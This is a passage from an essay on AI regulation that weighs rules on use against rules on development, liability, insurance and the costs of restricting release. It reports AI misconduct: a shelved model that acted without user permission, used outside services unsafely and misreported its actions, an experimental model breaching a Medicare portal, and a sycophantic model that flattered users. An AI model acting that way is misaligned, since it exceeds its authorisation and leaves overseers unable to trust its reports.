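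In 2022 the British government wrote that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and asked existing regulators to apply a light touch. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, recount that the release of ChatGPT late that year raised fears that this would not be enough. The government set up the institute now called AISI to monitor the risks, but it did not regulate frontier development. A new government promised in 2024 to do so, but had not when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. This history is evidence that officials lost confidence in regulating use alone, but it does not show that the approach failed.

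Rules on use are not always lighter than rules on development. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and the like. The bill's definition was so broad that a company might have needed both documents because a chatbot helped it draft a job advertisement. Perault would punish harmful conduct, whereas HB 1709 would have supervised many companies that had done nothing wrong. Rules for frontier developers would cover only about five to ten firms in the United States, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count.

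### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi helped develop a test for who should be responsible for an accident. In the traditional negligence test, associated with the American judge Learned Hand, a court asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposes that the court ask instead who is best placed to make that comparison and act on it. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider. For example, a quarry owner can put up a fence more easily than every villager can watch their step in the dark. An owner who has to pay for falls will decide whether the fence is worth building.

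Suppose an AI developer can correct a flaw once for $10 million. If it doesn't, 10,000 deployers must each spend $50,000 to work around it, for a total of $500 million, so the developer should be responsible. But suppose the hazard arises only in hiring, and only 50 employers use the model for that. They can deal with it for $2.5 million in total, so the employers should be responsible, because making the developer spend $10 million would be wasteful. At these prices, the two solutions cost the same when there are 200 deployers.

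The deployers could in principle solve the larger problem without any law. If each of the 10,000 paid the developer $1,000, the developer could afford the correction and each deployer would save $49,000. But they would have to know about the flaw, organise the payment and have a reason to care, which they may not have if the harm falls on somebody else.

The comparison also has to include the useful work that a correction obstructs. Curl and Rozenshtein call interventions further upstream "more blunt". A developer that stops its model from discussing virology in detail may obstruct a terrorist, but it also obstructs people developing vaccines. An employer that changes how it screens applicants does not affect anyone else's use of the model. If a flaw would cause only $1 million of harm in total, neither correction in the example is worth making.

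In practice, people rarely have such neat figures. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of an AI system that produces false but plausible medical information, which a user then relies on. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the information could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these would have been cheapest. As a starting point, they suggest holding developers and deployers responsible for unpredictable failures, and users responsible for deliberate misuse. Holding users responsible works only if the authorities can find them.

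### Hammers, aircraft, medicines and explosives

The same reasoning helps explain why governments regulate some makers and leave others alone. Inspecting hammer makers would add little protection, because a buyer can see if the head is loose, one hammer can hurt only a few people at a time, and the police can often find whoever swung it.

Authorities certify aircraft engines in advance because passengers cannot inspect them and one design error can endanger everyone who flies on that type of aircraft. Patients cannot tell by looking at a pill whether it damages the liver, so the manufacturer has to run trials. Explosives are dangerous even when they work properly. The United States licenses their makers and sellers because one buyer can kill many strangers, and punishing the buyer afterwards does not undo the deaths.

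Governments that regulate the makers of aircraft, drugs and explosives also regulate the users. Pilots need licences, doctors control prescriptions, and people who buy explosives need permits. Comparing AI to these products therefore doesn't support regulating only developers and leaving users alone.

AI can resemble any of these products. A model that corrects spelling is much like a hammer. A model with a tendency its users cannot detect is more like a pill with an unknown side effect, and one that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be more like dynamite.

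Medicines and aircraft are imperfect precedents, however, because each has a main purpose. A regulator approves a medicine for a particular illness and weighs the side effects against the benefit to people who have it. Nobody can do this for every use of a general-purpose model, as Wang and colleagues would point out. Explosives are a closer match. People use them for mining, demolition and setting off avalanches safely, and the law controls them because of what they can do, whatever the buyer intends. But legislators cannot recognise a dangerous model as reliably as chemists can identify an explosive.

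### How rules on developers choose their targets

Legislators do not want to burden every student who trains a small model, so they need a way to decide which developers a law should cover. According to Third Way, a think tank in Washington, laws most often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set it at 10^26, ten times higher. A chip that performs a million billion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 10,000 of them would take almost four months.

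Compute is an attractive basis for regulating AI because regulators can measure it and few companies can afford enough for large training runs. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can track the resources these runs need and roughly predict a model's abilities from what goes into it. The burden of regulation then falls on big companies that can bear it. But he also sees increasing evidence that developers are moving away from the kind of training these predictions depend on.

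Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the problem with two models that OpenAI released in September 2024. o1 was trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Models of this kind also do better on many tasks when they have longer to think, but a training threshold doesn't count the computing power this uses. Hundreds of small models working together might also be more dangerous than one large model and still not be covered by the rule.

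A compute threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed any fixed figure. SB 1047's sponsors tried to prevent this by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million. Wang and colleagues warn that a compute rule could cover a harmless climate model and miss a program that spreads misinformation.

Even counting the operations is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computing power a developer uses to generate training data. It is also unclear whether a model below the threshold should count if a model above it helped to design it. States could answer these questions differently, and developers could adjust their training to stay just under the threshold.

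Wang and colleagues describe a similar case with crops. European rules on genetically modified organisms targeted a specific technique for altering DNA. Seed producers avoided the rules by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations instead. The resulting crops may be at least as risky.

A threshold can still be useful. The minimum driving age is a poor measure of maturity, but it is easy to check, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often need such proxies. An inaccurate threshold does less damage if developers above it only have to test their models and report the results than if they need permission to release them. European officials can also designate capable models below the threshold, although they need the expertise to recognise them.

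The obvious alternative, regulating any model that has dangerous abilities, has two problems. Experts disagree about how to measure these abilities, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would have a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring the developer under the rules.

They propose to regulate companies instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They compare this to finance, where many rules depend on the size of the institution. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight by managing it badly, whereas a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. An AI developer can also make a safe product risky, for example by weakening its security. Rules for the whole company could cover theft of its technical secrets, sabotage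 by an employee and internal use of unreleased models, much of which rules about a model's properties would miss.

ICLE recommends something similar for medical software, although it opposes state rules on how developers design models. Approval rules written for pacemakers are designed for devices that stay the same, so they do not suit software that learns from new cases. ICLE would let the Food and Drug Administration approve a manufacturer's methods of testing and monitoring, then allow the software to improve within set limits.

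Spending is an imperfect proxy for risk too. A spending threshold would miss a company that builds a dangerous model for little money and cover one that spends $1 billion on a harmless model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think their threshold would need less frequent updating because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. They leave open what the rules would require, so a legislature could use the threshold to require a short annual report or a strict licence. California's 2025 law on frontier AI combines a threshold for models with one for companies. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

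A proposal published by Lawfare would have the industry write and enforce its own rules under government supervision. The rules would apply to all frontier developers, who could appeal to the supervisor and then to the courts. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority already regulates American stockbrokers this way. A post published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites this authority as an example of regulation that keeps pace with an industry. It also concedes that the risks from frontier models are "very much real" and that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

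### Which hazards belong where

Rules on use suit hazards that depend on circumstances the deployer knows best. An employer can find out whether its software rejects too many older applicants, and a hospital can check whether a diagnostic tool works on its own patients. Rules on use also suit fraud, if the authorities can catch the fraudster. A developer would have to guess at all these circumstances, and might make the model worse for everyone else to be safe.

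Rules on development make sense for flaws that spread to many products and that customers can't see or correct. They also make sense for hazards inside the developer's company, such as a dangerous test or the theft of a model. The case for them is strongest where a model could help someone beyond the law's reach kill many people, because any punishment would come too late.

Some hazards call for regulating both the development and the use of AI, since a careless developer and a careless deployer can each contribute to what an AI agent does. For material that is harmful in any context, such as images of child sexual abuse, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that it may be right to hold everyone in the chain liable.

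Perault's principle therefore works for many everyday harms, but it does not cover some of the most serious ones. An advocate could accept these exceptions and still oppose requiring approval before a model is released. A legislature can also require developers to disclose what they know about a model, or make them pay for damage it causes.

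## Whether markets and lawsuits make developers careful

Suppose a developer sells an agent that does the bookkeeping for small businesses, and the agent deletes a customer's invoices. The customer moves to a competitor, warns other businesses and perhaps sues for the cost of rebuilding its records. The developer's insurer raises the premium after the claim. A developer that expects all this will pay for better testing before it sells the agent. Huang, Zuckerberg and Sacks rely on this kind of pressure when they say that developers will be careful without a regulator's approval.

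A developer will pay for a precaution if it costs less than the losses the developer expects it to prevent. Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and its developer would have to pay for all of it. The developer's expected loss is $100 million. A precaution that halves the risk saves the developer $50 million on average, so it will pay $30 million for the precaution but not $70 million. This is also the best choice for society, because the precaution prevents $50 million of harm on average.

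Under this arrangement, the developer, who knows the product best, works out how to prevent damage. Officials don't have to predict what a new model will do or decide how to make it safe. If there is damage, a court has to establish who caused it and how much it cost, which is usually easier than predicting it beforehand.

Huang puts most of his trust in customers. He told the Salesforce conference that choosing between speed and safety is "a false choice", according to Mint. Zuckerberg wrote in a post that developers also face "significant liability if their models cause harm", according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. Sacks thinks that after the Hugging Face break-in, giving up some power for reliability is "simply good business", Asianet Newsable reported.

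Some people who want more regulation also think lawsuits help. The DT Next editorial *Product liability* calls liability an incomplete but powerful answer. It argues that lawsuits forced the makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to make their products safer or restrict access to them. Tobacco is a discouraging example, though, because researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, but the big American cigarette companies did not reach their main settlement with the states until 1998.

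### Two models held back

In 2026 two large developers held back AI models without being ordered to by a regulator. One of them, Meta, delayed Muse, which includes personalised agents, for several months. "We just did it as part of our day-to-day work," Zuckerberg wrote. He thought the delay was right for both the public and Meta, which is what we would expect if markets make developers careful.

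However, Zuckerberg is the main source for this story, and he told it while arguing against a general slowdown. He did not explain in his post what Meta had found or changed. Companies postpone products for many reasons, and citing safety makes them look better than citing many of the others.

The other model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October through ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. It gave up on difficult tasks less often than its predecessor. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued without asking the user's permission and used outside services when this could be unsafe. It also did not always report truthfully what it had done. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the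 model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is better evidence than the Muse delay, because the company named the faults and gave up a planned launch. It did so a day before its annual developer conference, when it would normally want something new to show. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Market pressure can explain the decision well, since a business that lets an agent handle its accounts wants the agent to respect its permissions and tell the truth.

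But OpenAI was under other pressure too. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue agents that week, and Florida had been suing the company since June, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. OpenAI may have wanted to reassure legislators as well as customers. If so, the caution that advocates credit to the market came partly from the threat of new laws.

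OpenAI also gave up little by cancelling the release. It could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, and on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company used the time to set up stronger safeguards. The short delay was not a failure if it was long enough to correct the faults. But two cases of restraint don't show how often developers have released models despite similar doubts, since developers have little reason to announce that they did so.

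### People who are not customers

Customers punish a developer mainly for harm to themselves. Zuckerberg's argument is about agents that "don't do what they ask", so it doesn't cover a fraudster who is satisfied because his agent helps him rob a pensioner. The pensioner isn't a customer, so she can't punish the developer by taking her business elsewhere.

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was not yet selling the model, so the model had no customers to lose. Customers of its other products might still have left because they thought less of the company, as Sacks would expect. If they did, OpenAI withstood the loss comfortably, since in November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg.

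Customers may even reward a dangerous feature. AI Productivity reports that people who have sued OpenAI allege it released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them even when this could harm them. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o especially flattering. Users complained about the flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But when the company replaced GPT-4o that August, many users were so attached to it that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers.

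Lawsuits can help where customers have no reason to act, because the victim does not need to have bought the product. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to the lawsuits, ChatGPT had encouraged his delusion that she was spying on him. The executor of Adams's estate is suing OpenAI in a Californian court, and Soelberg's estate is suing in a federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the second case merely because the first existed. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge as distinguishing the harm ChatGPT allegedly caused Soelberg from the harm it allegedly caused Adams. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either death. Still, Sacks's trust in liability addresses harm to people who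 aren't customers better than Huang's trust in customers does.

### Faults that buyers cannot see

Even customers who care about safety can reward it only if they can recognise it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how the market for second-hand cars can fail when buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one. They will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling.

The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose two developers sell similar agents, and one spends an extra $20 per customer on testing. Customers would pay $30 more for the safer agent if they knew which one it was. Since they do not, both agents sell for the same price, and the careful developer earns $20 less per customer. It will be tempted to stop testing, although everyone would be better off if it continued.

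Markets sometimes solve this problem without the state. American insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, which tests electrical goods, and many shops will not stock an appliance without its mark. Zuckerberg similarly wants more independent evaluators for AI, but it is unclear whether anyone can test a general-purpose model as conclusively as an electrical appliance.

GPT-6.1 Astra had a fault that would have been particularly hard for customers to judge. If an agent changes a file without permission and then reports that it did not, its user may never find out. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests, so the public depended on the company's willingness to look for the fault and act on it.

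Buyers can also receive bad information. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it had claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They object, for example, to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also describes allegations that some of OpenAI's safeguards are easy to get around. OpenAI has yet to answer these claims at trial, but if they are true, parents trying to choose a safe product could have been misled into choosing a harmful one.

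### Harm that nobody traces

A victim can sue only after noticing the harm and finding out who caused it. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, more than two months after the breach. The company that might have to pay was therefore also the one that reported it. If a criminal had used an open-weight model on a private computer, perhaps nobody would have reported the breach.

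Developers have less reason to take precautions when some harm can't be traced to them. The $30 million precaution was worth taking because it saved the developer $50 million. If victims can identify the developer and prove their case only half the time, the precaution saves the developer $25 million, so the developer will refuse it even though it still prevents $50 million of harm. Courts could correct this by doubling the damages in the cases they hear, but they would have to know roughly how many cases never reach them.

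Liability also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about incidents. The eight attorneys general cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and other developers may conclude that a frank report invites a lawsuit. A company that hides an incident risks worse trouble if somebody discovers it, but it may think discovery is unlikely. This is one reason a legal duty to report incidents can make liability work better.

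### What American law offers victims

Sacks counts on product liability, but American software companies have had little exposure to it. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball describes an implicit "liability wall" around software. Companies sell it as is, and their terms of service disclaim responsibility for what goes wrong. Courts stopped accepting such disclaimers for physical goods decades ago. Victims also have trouble proving that something intangible caused physical damage, and lawyers have struggled to define what a reasonably careful programmer would do.

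Product liability is also less strict than its reputation suggests. If a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer has to pay however careful it was. But complaints about AI products are usually about the design, which all the copies share, and seldom about a flaw in one copy. Ball explains that since 1998 an influential guide for American judges has recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. This resembles asking whether the maker was careless. A victim normally has to show that the developer could reasonably have designed the model differently, which is hard for someone who cannot see how the developer trained it.

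Lawsuits may also give developers too little reason to prevent purely financial losses. Suppose an agent disables a payment company's computers and a hundred restaurants lose a weekend's income. American courts often refuse damages to businesses like these because the accident injured nobody and damaged nothing they owned. If the restaurants have no claim, liability for their losses cannot make a developer careful.

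Still, lawsuits against AI developers have begun to make some headway. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's words are protected speech. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle this and similar cases. The settlement may help the families, but as AI Productivity points out, it creates no precedent.

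Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They say ChatGPT encouraged him and discussed methods with him. *Raine v. OpenAI* is now one of a group of cases before the Superior Court in San Francisco. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate twelve of them and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, as The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises. At least five of the cases concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to the plaintiffs' account in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

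By mid-October more people had sued, and their lawyers expected the new cases to join the same proceeding. Published accounts up to then report no verdict in the *Raine* case. Florida's suit and those of the eight other states will run at the same time, so nine state courts may reach different conclusions on much the same allegations. Much of this litigation relies on old consumer protection law, which supports the view that existing law can deal with AI. It is too early to know whether the plaintiffs will win.

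Lawsuits can change a company's behaviour before anyone wins them. In September 2025, weeks after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls. The following month, Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators were also questioning both companies by then, so the lawsuits may not be the only cause. But these changes are probably the best evidence that liability can influence AI developers. The families who sued knew which chatbots their children had used and had found thousands of words of conversation to show a court. A third party harmed by an unidentified AI agent may have no comparable evidence.

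### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive includes strict liability rules for software, which apply from December 2026. Constantin presents the directive as the choice Sacks recommends, since it relies on liability. But the EU also has the AI Act, which imposes duties before any harm occurs, so European liability supplements regulation rather than replacing it.

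The directive removes several obstacles that American victims face. A company cannot avoid liability through its terms of service. If someone presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the victim shows that this is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

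Even under strict liability, a developer pays for an accident involving its model only if the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. In most cases the developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often do not understand why a model behaves as it does.

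Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, such as death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. A European company in Hugging Face's position, or a health ministry whose portal an agent had entered, would have to use other laws. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity, which could leave people harmed by some open-weight models with nobody to sue under it.

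### Damage larger than the company

Even a perfect court cannot collect more than a company has. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose developers are strictly liable for any harm their models cause, and victims can always prove their case. Say a developer worth $10 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and could halve that risk by spending $1 billion.

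The precaution costs $1 billion and would save society an average of $2.5 billion, which is half a percent of $500 billion, so it is well worth the price. But the developer can lose no more than the $10 billion it is worth, so the precaution would save it at most $50 million on average. It therefore has no financial reason to spend the $1 billion. The table compares this with the earlier example, assuming the same developer faces both risks.

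| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | 10% chance of $1 billion | 1% chance of $500 billion |
| Cost of halving the risk | $30 million | $1 billion |
| Average saving to society | $50 million | $2.5 billion |
| Average saving to the developer | $50 million | $50 million |
| Does the developer gain by doing it? | Yes, $20 million | No, it loses $950 million |

The developer in the second case can mean no harm, know the exact risk, and still find that the precaution costs more than it saves the company. Its executives might take the precaution anyway because they do not want to hurt anyone, but then the public depends on their conscience rather than on the market or the courts.

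The problem is smaller for richer companies. A developer worth more than $200 billion would take the $1 billion precaution, because half a percent of $200 billion is $1 billion. OpenAI, at $1.25 trillion, is worth far more than that. So liability could still make the largest developers guard against a $500 billion disaster, while a start-up with an equally dangerous model would have much less reason to.

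But some disasters could cost more than any developer is worth. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the covid-19 pandemic would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Halving a 1% chance of an equally costly disaster would be worth $80 billion to society and about $6 billion to the owners of a $1.25 trillion company.

A high valuation also does not guarantee that victims would be paid. It reflects the profits investors expect, and those expectations could vanish along with the company's reputation. The owners would lose a lot, which gives them a reason to be careful, but there might be little left for victims. They would also have to compete with other creditors. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public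 Offerings Until Congress Acts*.

That opinion piece traces the problem to limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state accepts this rule for chemical companies partly because insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims of an explosion. No fund can pay for the worst harms that AI developers warn of, so the piece calls for licences and independent tests before release. Its argument is strongest for catastrophes, because compensation afterwards works well for smaller harms, such as a bookkeeping agent deleting invoices.

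### Charging for near misses

The American law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to keep liability as the main check on developers, even for catastrophes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he suggests that when a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss. The developer would then pay for a disaster before it happened, while it still had the money.

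In the example, the developer could pay only $10 billion of the $500 billion, leaving $490 billion unpaid. Since the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, the expected unpaid amount is $4.9 billion. Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that the model will cause a near miss with almost no damage. If a court charged the developer $9.8 billion for a near miss, the developer's expected payments would rise by the missing $4.9 billion. If the $1 billion precaution halves both risks, it would then save the developer an expected $2.5 billion, the same as it saves society.

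The scheme works only for disasters that usually come with a warning. If the chance of a near miss were only 10%, the court would have to charge $49 billion, which this developer does not have. Even if the court took everything the developer has, the precaution would save it only $550 million, so the developer would still refuse to spend $1 billion on it.

Courts would also have to set damages for a catastrophe that never happened. Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a judge who put the risk at 0.1% would award a tenth as much as one who put it at 1%. The developer could reasonably complain that its punishment depended on which experts the judge found convincing.

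American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court also held in 2003 that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they are ten or more times the victim's actual loss. Under that limit, the punitive damages for a near miss that did $1 million of damage would fall far short of $9.8 billion. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness more easily than the constitutional limit. Huge penalties for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to conceal them, unless the law punished concealment even more heavily.

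### Compulsory insurance and criminal penalties

Weil also recommends that governments require developers to buy insurance, as they do with drivers. This would increase the money available to victims. It would also make developers more careful, since an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to inspect a developer's precautions and charge careless companies more.

The developer in the example would need about $200 billion of cover for the $1 billion precaution to pay for itself through lower premiums. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, and one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower. American nuclear operators, who have had compulsory cover for decades, can together provide about $16 billion after an accident. Congress capped their liability at roughly that level, so the largest losses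 remain uncovered.

Insurers also have trouble pricing AI risk. They can predict car accidents because millions happen every year, mostly independently. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and a single flaw in a popular model could lead thousands of customers to file claims on the same day. An insurer that cannot tell a safe developer from a dangerous one will charge both the same premium, so neither will get a lower premium by being careful.

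A developer that cannot release a model without insurance needs an insurer's approval first, instead of an official's. Some opponents of government approval might prefer this, because insurers compete with each other and lose money when they misjudge a risk. But if no insurer will sell the policy, the requirement amounts to a ban. Anyone who accepts compulsory insurance therefore accepts that some models may have to wait for permission.

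Another suggestion is to threaten executives with prison, which could deter them even if their company were bankrupt. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* recommends criminal liability partly because its author does not trust the present American government to run a regulator. State prosecutors could act instead, but they would usually have to prove that an executive was at least reckless or criminally negligent, which an executive who followed normal industry practice could deny. The threat of prison might also discourage managers from asking for tests whose results could help convict them.

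Ball objects to expanding liability. He thinks software has driven American growth for two decades partly because it escaped the liability that burdened other industries, and he notes that covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers benefited from exemptions. Heavier liability could stop this progress. A developer might withhold a useful medical model because it would have to pay for every error, while patients would get most of the benefit. Sacks's alternative to government approval could also burden the small companies that Perault wants to protect from regulation.

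## What restrictions cost

Markets and lawsuits fail to prevent some harm, especially harm to outsiders and disasters too large for the responsible company to pay for. A restriction on release might prevent some of that harm, but it can also delay useful products and keep new companies out of a market. Established companies may gain influence over the regulator and shape its rules in their favor, and a rule can stay in force long after it is needed. Opponents of prior restrictions often cite all four drawbacks together, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

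### Delayed benefits

Thierer and Castillo O'Sullivan argue in Communications of the ACM that a family knows whom to blame if a new drug kills a relative, but may never hear about it if a regulator delays a drug that would have saved one. They say that up to 15,000 people died because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ulcer drug misoprostol too slowly. They also cite a Mercatus Center model of driverless cars, in which a 5% regulatory delay causes 15,500 extra deaths and a 25% delay causes 112,400.

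Such figures depend on the product being as good as its supporters hope. Thierer and Castillo O'Sullivan expect driverless cars to prevent up to 90% of road deaths, but if early models had been worse than human drivers, a delay would have saved lives. California has required permits for driverless cars for years, and Waymo, the leading operator, has expanded there anyway. But Waymo opened its first commercial service in Arizona, where the rules were looser, so the permits may have delayed service in California.

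The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of such costs in 1973. Since 1938, American drug makers had been required to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required them to prove that it worked, and ended the rule that let a drug go on sale if the FDA did not object in time. Peltzman used the growth of the drug market before 1962 to estimate that companies would have introduced around 40 new drugs a year under the old law. The actual average was about 16. He also found little sign that the new drugs were more effective than the old ones. By his estimate, patients lost more from having fewer new drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and the net loss was like a tax of 5 to 10% on their spending on medicines.

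Peltzman compared the years before and after the law, so he may have blamed it for a decline that had other causes. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had lighter rules at the time. They found that new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain. Drugs were apparently becoming harder to discover everywhere, although American rules probably made the decline worse.

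Peltzman may also have underestimated the benefits. He judged drugs partly by how well they sold, on the theory that doctors and patients learn to avoid drugs that do not work. But the FDA reviewed drugs that had gone on sale between 1938 and 1962 and eventually found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many doctors had evidently prescribed these products for years without noticing that they did not work.

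The 1962 law is an imperfect guide to AI because its main new requirement was proof that a drug worked, while proposals to test frontier models before release are mostly about safety. The FDA already had a safety rule, and had used it to keep thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies elsewhere, off the American market. Peltzman's study is therefore better evidence that an approval system can cause large losses than that a safety test necessarily does.

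### Fewer entrants

Compliance often costs about the same whatever a company's size. If a rule costs every developer $2 million a year, a start-up with $10 million in revenue spends 20% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 billion spends 0.002%. Costs like these will make some start-ups give up and keep others from being founded.

Economists have studied the effects of restrictions using the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%.

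In their analysis, the new apps that were never launched matter more than the existing apps that left the store. An app that leaves because it is not worth updating usually has few users, but nobody can tell beforehand which new app will succeed. If half as many developers try, consumers may lose nearly half of the future hits. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations did fall almost as steeply as the number of new apps overall. The researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they get from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

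In a response, researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) offer another explanation for the departures. Google had begun to remove outdated and low-quality apps from its store, which it had never done on that scale. On 29 March 2018, nearly two months before the law took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps in one day. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable drop.

Janßen and colleagues report that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. But Apple had started to reject apps built from commercial templates, which could account for some of that drop. The researchers also had no obvious control group, because the GDPR covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law's requirements and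 costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law clearly discouraged some developers, but these answers don't suggest that it removed a third of all apps.

Approval can be especially slow for the first company to develop a new kind of product. In a 2017 study of medical devices, the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first device of its kind spent 34% longer in FDA review than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months. She estimated that this delay cost more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to go first, as we would expect if they find it harder to pay for the wait.

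A device's technical novelty explained little of the delay. Reviews became much shorter once the FDA published clear guidelines on what it wanted to see. A regulator can therefore shorten the delay without lowering its standards, by telling applicants beforehand how it will judge them. This would be harder for frontier models, because experts do not yet agree on the right tests.

Exempting small companies protects start-ups but can discourage firms near the size limit from innovating. French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that firms just below 50 employees were unusually unlikely to innovate. When demand for their exports rose, they responded with less innovation than other firms, possibly because a successful invention might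 have made them grow past the limit.

From these patterns, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The rules discouraged small improvements but not radical inventions, perhaps because a firm that is going to cross the limit anyway wants a large enough gain to justify it. In a summary of the work, Aghion and colleagues stress that they measured the costs and not the benefits, so the rules could still be worth having if people value job security enough.

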